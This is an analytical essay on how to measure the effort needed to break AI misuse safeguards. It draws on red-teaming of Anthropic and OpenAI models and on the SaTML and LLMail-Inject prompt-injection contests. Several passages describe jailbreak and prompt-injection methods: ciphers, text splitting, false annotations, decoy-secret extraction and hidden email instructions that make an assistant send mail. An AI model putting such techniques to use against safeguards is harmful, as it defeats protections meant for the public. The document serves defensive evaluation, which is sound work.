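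Live scores speed up the attackers' work, as the grader did in the February 2025 demo. A tester who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that the last change of wording helped, even though the classifier still blocked the attempt, and can make more changes like it.

The testers found that certain false annotations could get a message past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. They disguised harmful requests with ciphers and other encodings, which led Anthropic to improve detection. They also split suspicious text into innocent-looking pieces and developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual checks. Anthropic writes that it responded to the jailbreak by restructuring the safeguards to address the underlying class of vulnerability rather than patching only that exploit.

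In the example with ten weaknesses, restructuring raises the average to 25 hours instead of 11. A thorough redesign is the change most likely to strengthen the system, but it also makes earlier test results the least useful as evidence, because the new design may have gaps that the old one didn't. A restructured system therefore needs new testing more than a lightly patched one does.

Anthropic's account, published in September 2025 while testing was still producing breaks, doesn't give the number of rounds, the hours spent or the results of retests. The institutes had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards. In his talk, Davies described the work with both companies as finding attacks, reporting them and fixing them together. Neither company presents this work as a measurement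 of how long the safeguards hold, so the problem lies in using a number from such a campaign as one.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, a figure that is now widely quoted. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times.

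AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI gave it to test had a configuration issue. The six hours therefore describe a system that OpenAI changed before launch, and AISI has no valid testing hours on the configuration that shipped. If the updates did not make the system easier to break, the six hours show only that breaking the launch version takes at least 2 hours on average, at 95% confidence. The true average could be far higher.

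Outside red teams also attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI writes that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. It similarly writes that in biology, sustained attacks by experts got the model itself to fail, but the monitor caught the important cases. These tests replayed known attacks, so they show that the patches did what OpenAI intended, but they didn't search for new attacks on the final version. OpenAI also describes the outside campaigns separately from AISI's test, so the cyber statement doesn't establish that AISI's own jailbreak had stopped working.

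OpenAI had nothing to gain by disclosing that the check had failed, so there is little reason to doubt its account. The GPT-5.5 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of its posts, summarizes how capable the model is at cyber tasks.

### GPT-5.6 and a break in every round

The same list has no title about the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, so the public record of AISI's work on them comes mainly from OpenAI. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system after each set of reports. In every round before the card was published, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed not to reduce its performance on public benchmarks.

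By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones. The launch version therefore included another set of patches, made after a round in which AISI had found jailbreaks. OpenAI promised additional testing but gave no results.

The repeated breaks may have happened because the patches were narrow, each closing the attack that AISI reported and leaving most of the others open, as in the example with ten weaknesses. Or the safeguards may have improved a lot between rounds while AISI's testers improved just as quickly. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw the classifiers' labels in real time. Telling these explanations apart would require the hours spent on each round and a second team that had not seen the earlier versions.

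Under either explanation, a team with AISI's skill and access would probably break the launch version within hours. An outsider without that access would need longer, perhaps much longer, but the rounds provide no way to estimate how much.

The four private organisations began their tests on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI dated the card 9 July. Over those five weeks OpenAI kept changing its policies and safeguards in response to the testers' findings, and it reports that it had dealt with all of them before launch. The final version probably existed, and could be tested, for only the last part of that time. As with GPT-5.5, a clean record at launch means that the reported attacks had stopped working.

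The target changed again the following month, when OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that they have the same set of safeguards as the July models, but some of those safeguards depend on the model. Refusal training is part of the model itself. Sol also has classifiers that read patterns in its internal activity, and OpenAI trains and tunes these separately for each model because the patterns differ. The red-teaming done in July remains good evidence about the classifiers that read only text, but its value for the rest of the system depends on how much the model changed.

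## Campaign designs that limit or record these effects

Organisers can design a campaign to prevent some of these effects and to record others so that analysts can correct for them later. Each control has a drawback, and a few reduce one bias but increase another.

### Freezing the target

Freezing the target system means that testers spend all their hours on the same version, which is why Anthropic froze it for the February 2025 demo. However, known vulnerabilities stay open until the campaign ends. A developer that serves customers with the same system can freeze a separate copy for the testers and patch the live one, but the results then describe the copy rather than the live system.

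Contest organisers have no customers to protect, so they can more easily freeze the system under attack. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, held at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, in which teams first built defences and then attacked each other's. Each defence had to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. Teams could use a prompt, a short program that edited the model's output, and a second language model that did the same. The organisers checked that each defence still let the model answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of 72.

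Nobody could change a defence once the attacks began. Attackers could chat with any defence without limit in a practice stage, then had ten guesses to extract a fixed secret in a scored stage. They held 137,063 chats, and every defence was broken by at least one team.

Because the defences stayed the same, the organisers could count how many teams broke each one. That count would have meant little if the defenders had patched after the first break. But a frozen defence is also easier for attackers to study. Several teams planted false secrets as decoys, and attackers extracted these one by one and told the model to ignore them, until it revealed the real secret. A defender able to change the decoys every day might have lasted longer.

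The scoring also left out the effort spent on practice. A team lost 50 points from a base of 1,050 for each scored chat but lost nothing for practice chats, so a team that practised for 100 chats and then succeeded on its second scored chat would get the same score as one that did so without practising. The organisers labelled each published chat as practice or scored, so an analyst can count both.

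Separating the defence and attack phases stops defenders from reacting to attacks, but attackers can still use what they learned as defenders. Two of the three best attacking teams had also built top-three defences. They may simply have been the strongest teams, but participants also often guessed, correctly according to Debenedetti and colleagues, that other teams' defences would resemble their own.

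### Patching between rounds

A developer can patch a system during a campaign and still keep the target fixed within each round by making patches only between rounds. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which Microsoft and its partners did this. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, with hidden instructions meant to make it send an email of its own. They knew which defences they faced, and after each submission they learned how far it had got, for example whether a detector had caught it.

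The first phase ran from December 2024 to early February 2025, with 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April, which brought 110 new teams and 90,916 submissions.

In the contest's second phase, no submission got past the combined defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the first phase. The share of distinct emails that made the assistant use its email tool also fell, from about 15% to just under 10%.

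The contest can't show which patch helped, because the organisers made six changes at once. They updated a text classifier, used newer models in a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and rewrote the instructions of a language model acting as judge. They also added defensive instructions, removed special markers from the emails and blocked known attacks. The attackers' task changed too, because the second phase used only two of the four original inbox scenarios. Abdelnabi and colleagues considered it infeasible to run a separate contest to test each change.

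Organisers should also fix the end date in advance, or explain any extension. The first phase ran two weeks past the date announced in Help Net Security's *Microsoft: "Hack" this LLM-powered service and get paid*. Nothing suggests that the results prompted this extension. But if organisers end a campaign as soon as a long run without breaks looks impressive, the rule of three will overstate the safeguard's strength.

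### Reporting hours for each version

Developers can keep patching throughout a campaign if they report the red-teaming hours and successful attacks for each version, including the hours since the last change. This adds almost no work, but it makes the headline result less impressive because the version that ships has often been tested for the fewest hours.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly reported their four systems separately. A combined rate of one high-risk vulnerability per 80,000 queries (21 in about 1.69 million) would not have described any of the four, whose individual rates ranged from one per 53,000 queries to one per 198,000.

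Minor patches can split a campaign into dozens of versions, each tested for a few hours. Depending on the change, hours spent on earlier versions may still count towards a lower bound, so the developer needs to report what each patch changed and when.

### Trying known attacks first

AISI's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours mixed the time to apply a public attack with the time to invent a new one. To measure each, a team can first try a fixed, dated list of public attacks and record whether any works and how long that takes, then time the search for new attacks separately.

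The drawback is that the team has to keep attacking a system it has already broken, as AISI's team would have had to do with the earlier system. Timm and colleagues' leaderboard measures only the cost of applying known techniques.

The LLMail-Inject organisers tried to prevent the reuse of attacks that had succeeded in the first phase. They had a language model paraphrase each sentence of those attacks many times. A second model converted the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that the organisers could measure how far each paraphrase was from its original. The system then blocked any new email containing a sentence closer to an original than that original's most distant paraphrase.

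This method reliably catches only rewordings like those the paraphrasing model writes. An attacker may get past it by rewording a sentence in some other way or by using the same trick in a completely different email. The blocklist is also an extra safeguard, so results from the second phase don't apply to a product without one.

### Limiting what attackers share

An organiser can forbid attackers to share, make sharing expensive for them, or physically separate them. Most campaigns use the first two.

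In 2025 OpenAI required participants in its bounties for the biology safeguards of ChatGPT agent, and later GPT-5, to sign non-disclosure agreements. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its questions and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. The agreements covered participants' prompts and findings and the model's answers, so a jailbreak should not have reached other participants or the public collections that attackers use in later campaigns.

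Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether two breaks were copies of each other, or how many distinct approaches failed. Even under an agreement, someone who took part in the first bounty could use the same ideas in the second without telling anyone.

An embargo avoids part of this problem. Entrants in both the SaTML and LLMail-Inject contests agreed in advance that the organisers could publish their attacks. The organisers did so afterwards, so rivals could not read the attacks during the contests but researchers could study them later. This works for contests about leaking a made-up secret or sending a harmless email, but a developer can't publish transcripts that contain instructions for a weapon.

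Both contests also discouraged sharing. Each time another team broke a SaTML defence, the teams that had already broken it lost 15% of their points for that defence. The first three teams to break a defence got bonuses. LLMail-Inject applied the same 15% reduction and required entries to be the entrant's own original work, though such a rule is hard to enforce.

These rules discourage people from sharing prompts, but both contests had a public leaderboard. LLMail-Inject's leaderboard showed how many teams had solved each challenge, so everyone could see which ones were breakable and worth the effort. Organisers could hide the scores until the end, but LLMail-Inject's organisers used the leaderboard to keep people engaged.

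Isolated teams repeat each other's failures. To measure the effects of isolation and sharing, an organiser could randomly assign some participants to work alone and others to a group that shares everything, then compare the hours spent per distinct break. Random assignment matters because groups that form on their own, like the Discord communities in earlier studies, probably contain more experienced people.

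### Fresh attackers and random order

Testers who attacked version 1 know things that help them on version 2. Using new testers for each version removes this advantage, which makes testing hours easier to compare across versions. But good red-teamers are scarce, and new ones spend their first hours learning what veterans already know. Their results reflect what attackers new to the product can do, while a developer may worry more about someone who has been attacking its products for a year.

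A developer can measure improvement in both the safeguards and the attackers by giving each new version to two teams, one experienced and one new. If the experienced team takes about as long to break each version while new teams take longer, the safeguards are improving about as fast as the attackers. AISI's repeated rounds with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 lack this evidence.

LLMail-Inject's second phase came close to this design, since 110 new teams joined. The organisers published an anonymous team identifier and timestamp for each submission, which should help analysts separate new teams from returning ones. But teams chose whether to take part, so those that returned were probably the most motivated from the first phase.

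When the same people test several models, the organiser can randomise the order. If half the teams start with each of two models, the organiser can compare the models using only the times from each team's first model. For models like those in the earlier example, which take 200 and 20 hours to break from scratch, this gives the true ratio of ten.

This discards every later test, so comparing five models would take at least five teams to get one clean time for each. An analyst can recover some information from the later tests by estimating how much earlier breaks speed up later ones, but this needs many teams. It also requires people to follow the order, which entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were free to ignore.

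### Asking attackers how long they worked

Query logs do not record planning, so Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to report how long they spent on each attack they submitted. From the third system onwards, participants also had to document how they developed each attack. The campaigns used eight questions, and the maximum payment was between $25,000 and $35,000.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Hours reported by finders |
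|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | Average of 27 for the four attacks that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 100 for the one attack that answered all eight |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | Average of 33 for all five |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 30 |

The hours do not rise steadily from system to system, and they should not be expected to, because they exclude the time of everyone who found nothing.

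Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final system had the longest minimum time to a vulnerability, at 30 hours. But the minimum tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities. If the times were independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 finds would take about 2.3 hours on average, while a single find would take 30. The longer minimum therefore largely reflects that people found fewer vulnerabilities in the final system.

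For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, with the grading checklists. It raised the maximum payment, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material and higher pay probably helped attackers, which would make the later systems look weaker. Lower pay for partial attacks would make them look stronger, since people may not have bothered to submit an attack that answered six of the eight questions, although it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

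The query counts include only users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who used the free access for something other than red-teaming. This threshold could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers, whom the developer would most need to count.

Self-reported hours also can't correct for who took part. The universal jailbreaks of the two-classifier sequence, for example, came from experts outside the bounty.

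### Replaying old attacks

Developers can also save the attacks from one campaign and run them on the next version. Replay takes little effort and tests every version against the same attacks. A successful replay proves that the new version is vulnerable, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is secure, because people designed the attacks for a different system.

Suppose two classifiers are equally strong, and each misses a different 1% of all possible attacks. Testers collect 100 attacks that beat the first classifier, and the developer replays them on the second. About one gets through. The second classifier appears nearly perfect, although new attackers would find it as easy to beat as the first. If the developer instead replayed attacks that beat the second classifier on the first, the first would appear nearly perfect.

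After the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues replayed a 10% sample of its queries against improved classifiers. A weakness of this replay is that no red-teamer had yet targeted those classifiers. In a separate automated test with new jailbreak attempts, the improved system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

LLMail-Inject lets researchers check how well a replay predicts what new attackers will do. Abdelnabi and colleagues took every distinct email that had made the assistant call its email tool, whether or not a defence had caught it, and ran each detector on the emails from both phases. This comparison avoids the illusion in the example because they didn't select only emails that had evaded a particular detector.

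| Detector | Share of first-phase attacks detected | Share of second-phase attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated text classifier | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Internal-activity detector, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Internal-activity detector, using Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Replay correctly showed that the update had improved the text classifier, by 7.4 percentage points on the old attacks and 6.2 on the new ones. But it underestimated how often the classifier would miss attacks from people who came back for another round. The updated version missed 32% of the old attacks and 51% of the new ones. The judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%.

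The internal-activity detector did better on the new attacks, so replay doesn't always overstate how well a safeguard works. In the first phase, emails that made the assistant act were also more likely to trigger a detector. Perhaps attackers had to push harder against the second phase's stronger instructions and left clearer traces in the model's activity, but the contest didn't test this.

The organisers also replayed attacks on models that entrants had never targeted. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, and 22.8% of the time on GPT-5. These rates show that the models were vulnerable, but the gap between them doesn't measure how much longer a person would need to break GPT-5.

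Developers often use old attacks to train safeguards, which can make replaying those attacks even less informative. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by testing on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Excluding all of a red-teamer's prompts from training is better than excluding random prompts, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other.

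### Counting the people who failed

After a campaign ends, analysts can use statistics to correct some errors that its design allowed. The easiest to correct is averaging only the times of people who succeeded.

Suppose ten people attack a system. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and the other seven give up after 40 hours each. The successful people took 20 hours on average, but the group worked 340 hours in total, or about 113 hours per break. Statisticians call the seven unfinished times censored, because the analyst knows only that a break would have taken each of those people more than 40 hours.

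The simplest model handles censored times directly. Someone who breaks the system at hour t contributes λ × e^(−λt) to the probability of the data, and someone who stops without a break at hour t contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying these for everyone gives

λ^d × e^(−λT)

where d is the number of breaks and T is everyone's total hours. The value of λ that makes this largest is d/T, which is 3/340 in the example.

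Abdelnabi and colleagues report the average number of submissions a team made before its first success, counting only teams that succeeded. In the hardest inbox scenario, that average was about 55 for the text classifier and 535 for the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier there, but only 32% beat the judge. If unsuccessful teams made as many submissions on average as successful ones, the totals would be about 92 and 1,680 submissions per success, and the judge would take 18 times as many submissions to beat as the classifier, rather than 10. This correction is rough because the averages may cover both models.

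The correction assumes that people who stop are as likely to succeed in the next hour as those who continue. That assumption fails if people quit because they are stuck, or because they get bored with a target that is too easy, as some students did in Olovsson and colleagues' experiment. Organisers can ask people why they stopped.

Analysts can also treat each person as one trial, which avoids adding hours together. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty beat the classifiers on all ten questions. By the rule of three, another participant from the same pool, working about as long, would have at most a 1.6% chance of doing so, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't assume a constant break rate. It still requires that participants worked independently on a fixed target, and it doesn't apply to someone who keeps trying for a year.

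Attackers also differ too much for a single break rate to describe them all. If every attacker had the same constant break rate, the standard deviation of the time to a break would equal the average. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat the text classifier needed about 89 submissions on average, with a standard deviation of 426. A few teams must have needed thousands, while many needed hardly any. An analyst can account for this by giving each attacker their own break rate, drawn from a distribution estimated partly from the data.

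### Counting copies once

The published SaTML chats show how much the number of breaks depends on the way an analyst counts them.

| What counts as one break | Breaks | Chats per break |
|---|---|---|
| Every successful chat | 5,461 | 25 |
| Every distinct opening message that led to success | 1,548 | 89 |
| Every pairing of a team with a defence it broke | 610 | 225 |
| Every distinct set of first 20 characters in a successful chat | 408 | 336 |

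The first count measures how often people reused something that worked. The third treats a team's repeated successes against one defence as one break, which makes sense for measuring how many teams could break a defence. The last is a crude way to group variations on a template, because it would group different attacks that open with the same greeting and would separate copies that open differently.

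To estimate discovery effort, the analyst should group copied breaks with their original and count each group once. The analyst should also subtract the hours spent copying, because nobody was searching during them. When calculating a confidence interval by resampling, the analyst should resample whole groups so that copies don't make the interval too narrow.

### Letting the rate change

To handle patches and public disclosures, the analyst can let the break rate depend on both. For an attacker working on version v, the rate becomes

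λ_v × m^x

where λ_v is the version's own rate, x is 1 if somebody has already made a working attack on that version public and 0 if not, and m is how many times a disclosure multiplies the rate.

Here is an invented campaign in which someone posts a working jailbreak online and the developer patches it soon afterwards.

| Period | Hours | Breaks | Hours per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, before the post | 400 | 2 | 200 |
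| Version 1, after the post | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Version 2 | 350 | 1 | 350 |
| Whole campaign | 800 | 13 | 62 |

The post multiplied the break rate by 40. An analyst who ignored it would find 12 breaks in 450 hours for version 1, or one per 37.5 hours, and conclude that the patch had made the system more than nine times as hard to break. Compared with version 1 before the post, version 2 appears only 1.75 times as hard to break. This is weak evidence that the patch helped, because if it had made no difference to attackers who needed a new idea, the three breaks in this comparison would have favoured version 2 at least this strongly 55% of the time.

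The analyst can extend the formula to allow for practice by multiplying the rate by h^(k − 1), where h is the person's hours. But the analyst needs observed breaks to estimate each added parameter, and a strong safeguard produces only one or two. One solution is to estimate m and k on a deliberately weakened version, where breaks are common, and use those values for the strong one. This assumes that people learn and copy in the same way on both versions, which is plausible if the two are close in strength but doubtful if they are far apart.

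### What a campaign has to log

These corrections require knowing when each attempt happened, how long the work took, who made the attempt, which version it targeted, and where the idea came from. The table compares what three campaigns recorded.

| Fact | SaTML contest | LLMail-Inject | Cunningham and colleagues' bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Order of messages in each chat, and whether it was practice | Time of each submission | Query logs and self-reported development time |
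| Person | User and team | Anonymous team identifier | User account |
| Version | Defence and model | Phase, model, scenario and defence | System under test |
| Source of the idea | Descriptions by winning teams | Descriptions by top-ranked teams | Participants' account of how they developed an attack |

None of the three recorded the source of the idea for every attempt in a form that an analyst could use. A menu on the submission form could record it, with options such as the participant's own idea, a public post, a teammate, another model or an earlier campaign. People competing for prizes have a reason to claim originality, so organisers would also need to compare texts, as Chen and colleagues did for Tensor Trust.

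The version record should include the exact configuration, including thresholds and which protections were on, and the build of the surrounding software. The build matters because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers work.

Organisers should count distinct attempts as well as submissions, because a repeated attempt isn't a new idea. LLMail-Inject received 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 distinct emails. Some entrants tried the same email against several defences, and others resubmitted an email because the models' responses varied.

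### UK AISI's principles

In UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, the institute proposes a step-by-step process and supplies a template for developers. Its summary, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, describes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers and assumptions the developer has in mind.
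2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they are good enough, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

AISI also recommends that outside organisations gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, and sees value in publishing a redacted version of the justification.

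The first step addresses whose effort matters, which effort figures often leave unclear. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, for example, the attacker of most concern was a non-expert who would probably copy a jailbreak, but the hours came from people trying to invent one. A developer who stated the attacker, as AISI recommends, would have to explain why the testers' hours are evidence about that attacker.

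The third step allows red-teaming of either the whole system or single components, so the developer has to say which it tested. Testing on existing datasets is a form of replay and has the same limits.

The fourth step treats a safeguard's strength as changing after launch even if the safeguard itself doesn't, so an effort figure needs a date as well as a version. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own experience, and warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can overfit its safeguards to them.

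AISI's summary lists kinds of evidence but no particular measurements. A developer could follow it and still add together the hours spent on several versions, or leave out how many testers had seen an earlier one. Published campaigns differ on these points. Sharma and colleagues gave total hours with an interval and a clear definition of a break. OpenAI gave one total for three campaigns on its biology safeguards, and AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 applies to a version that OpenAI changed before launch.

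The contests published the most complete records because their secrets were harmless. A developer testing biology safeguards can't release its transcripts, but it could publish the number of testers, hours spent and breaks found for each version without revealing any prompts. It could also give the full log to an outside assessor to check which breaks were copies and which patches might have reopened old holes.

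## Evaluations that count patching as part of the defence

Developers of public products retrain classifiers and close holes as reports come in, while attackers post jailbreaks online, trade them and adapt each other's. One view is that an evaluation should include both the patching and the sharing, because a frozen test with isolated attackers measures a situation that will not occur. However, freezing the target and isolating the attackers makes an hour of red-teaming easier to interpret.

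The hours recorded in the frozen test can overstate the system's strength against someone who copies a jailbreak the morning after its discovery, and understate it against someone who tries the same text after the developer has patched it.

### A red team facing a moving target

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an evaluation that includes both effects. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Davies and others at AISI co-wrote the paper, and its method follows AISI's five steps. The example's hypothetical developer is concerned about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who act alone and want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

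The developer gives its red team a list of harmful requests and records how many each person gets the model to answer over time. This produces a curve for each red-teamer instead of a single time to a break.

Red-teamers may use anything a novice could, including social media, other AI models and a cash budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. If someone posts a jailbreak online, the red team should find it as quickly as an attacker would. The measured effort can therefore drop suddenly, and the developer wants to know when it does, so the red team keeps working for as long as the product is available, perhaps through a bounty. The developer also buys jailbreaks to patch them when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

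To patch, the developer collects jailbreaks that its output classifiers catch, that people report online or that arrive through the bounty. It adds them to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. During the test, it also updates them as soon as a red-teamer has had three requests answered, because Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice could use only about three answers a day while doing the rest of the project. Without this rule, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the next daily patch. The test would then count weeks' worth of answers, when a real novice would have had only a day's worth before the patch.

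Patching can greatly change the total effort an attack takes. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers, the first jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, and each replacement takes ten. If the system is never patched, one jailbreak is enough, which takes 50 hours. If the developer patches each jailbreak after three answers, the novice needs 20 jailbreaks and 240 hours (50 + 19 × 10). But if each patch blocks only the jailbreak's exact wording, and an hour of editing gets around it, the total is 69 hours.

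The developer therefore has to find out how well its patches work, which is difficult when red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate test for this case. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives them to different red-teamers, who then try to get requests answered while the developer issues patches. One discovery produces several measurements of patching, so the result depends less on chance. But these measurements all come from the same jailbreak idea, and the next jailbreak may be much harder to patch.

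Apart from patching, the developer doesn't train its safeguards on what the red team sends. If it did, the classifiers would learn those people's habits, and the evaluation would overstate how well the system resists other attackers. Patching is an exception because the developer would also patch a jailbreak found by a real attacker. Even so, a red team that worked for a year would leave many of its habits in the training data, which is a reason to keep recruiting new people.

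Banning red-teamers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their record. A separate team measures how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks.

### From hours to risk

The developer then has to decide whether this much effort would put novices off. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Its central equation shifts a novice's progress later in time:

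p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the chance that a novice succeeds after t days with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) is the same chance with the safeguards on. Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. At three requests a day, 60 requests take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice's chance of success on day 60 is what it would have been on day 20 without the safeguards.

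The delay prevents harm only if people give up. The model calculates expected annual harm as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from each success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. If 30% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 2% for 60, the safeguards prevent most of them from getting that far. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the uplift.

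Red-teaming supplies only E(r). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the harm and the novices' persistence, partly from tests of what the unprotected model can do. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. However, using it requires a developer to say how many hours would be enough, which reporting only the total red-teaming hours does not.

### When one jailbreak serves everyone

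The uplift model assumes that misuse attempts are independent, while the rule of three assumes this of jailbreak attempts. A jailbreak attempt is a single try at getting past the safeguards and may take a minute. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Their method lets red-teamers copy jailbreaks from anyone, so it doesn't need jailbreak attempts to be independent. It assumes only that one novice's project doesn't affect another's.

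Treating misuse attempts as independent is reasonable while no jailbreak is circulating, because people who work alone don't affect each other. But a public universal jailbreak would raise everyone's chances at once. Suppose 20 novices each make one attempt per year. Each has a 1% chance of success, or 20% if a universal jailbreak is public, and the chance that one is public in any given year is 10%. Averaged over all years, each novice has a 2.9% chance, so the expected number of successes is 0.58 per year.

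That average is right whether or not the attempts are independent, but the chance of a very bad year depends on whether they are. With 20 independent attempts at 2.9% each, three or more would succeed in about 2% of years. When the same jailbreak helps everyone, that rises to about 8%.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. A red team that tests the system in a year without a public jailbreak will measure something close to the 1% case, and the developer would then expect 0.2 successes per year, about a third of the true average.

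### Three months to respond

To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. Novices start projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards. Anyone partway through a project keeps their progress and from then on advances as quickly as they would with an unprotected assistant.

In this simulation, risk rises gradually because novices still need a long time to finish. In the published example, it crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer's policy allows one month to repair the safeguards or, if that proves impossible, to restrict access to the assistant, so the response appears to be fast enough.

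The three-month and one-month figures are both illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on example settings for their model. If a project took days instead of months, most of the delay would disappear. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, although a well-publicised one might.

The two periods also start at different times, since the three months run from the day the jailbreak appears and the one month runs from the day the developer realises that the risk is rising. If attackers had already used the jailbreak for ten weeks by then, a developer who took a month to respond would be too late. Such a delay is plausible, since one family of jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection took months to spread from Discord to Reddit. A jailbreak known only to a small group adds less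 risk than a public one, but its members would have had months to use it.

### How far a fast patch reaches

Frequent patching helps much more if each patch also blocks variations on the reported attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a classifier that checked the user's input. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy as extra training data.

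The best of five methods was to retrain the classifier on these examples. After it had seen one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants that the defence had not seen, such as requests encoded in a different way, succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

Most of this benefit came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, 12% succeeded when the classifier was trained only on the observed examples, and about 1.3% succeeded when it was also trained on the full set of imitations. A simpler method, which blocked text matching certain patterns, also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants.

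A 15-fold fall in the success rate means that an attacker who uses only variants of one strategy needs about 15 times as many attempts. This could add days of work for someone typing by hand, but perhaps only minutes for someone running a script, unless the developer bans the account first. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, so nobody studied the patched classifier and designed an attack around it, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might do. The variants also don't show how the classifier would perform against an entirely new strategy.

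*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a classifier that keeps learning from jailbreaks unlike its training data. The classifier needed more updates before it could block some jailbreaks, including requests in encoded text or a less common language.

On average, the classifier in the same study apparently forgot little of what it used to block when it was retrained. After the last update, its median F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, was 85% (range 85% to 86%) on the kinds of prompts it had originally learned from. A few old attacks could still have started working again without noticeably changing this score.

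*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) is less optimistic about earlier methods. It argues that guardrails that compare inputs with stored attacks generalise weakly to variants, and that new kinds of attack match none of a developer's existing rules. It also points out that AdaptiveGuard learns only from unusual-looking input, so a harmful request that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. The paper instead proposes looking for failures in a product's own traffic, with a small amount of human checking.

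### How long a patch takes

These experiments measure how much a patch blocks, but real attackers also benefit from the time before it arrives. Time-to-patch, the time from a jailbreak's first use until a fix takes effect, matters as much as the time attackers need to find a replacement.

Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak, uses it for p days until the developer patches it, then spends s days finding another. The share of time for which the attacker has a working jailbreak is p / (p + s):

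| Time to find a new jailbreak | Patch after 1 day | Patch after 7 days | Patch after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 days | 9% | 41% | 75% |
| 100 days | 1% | 7% | 23% |

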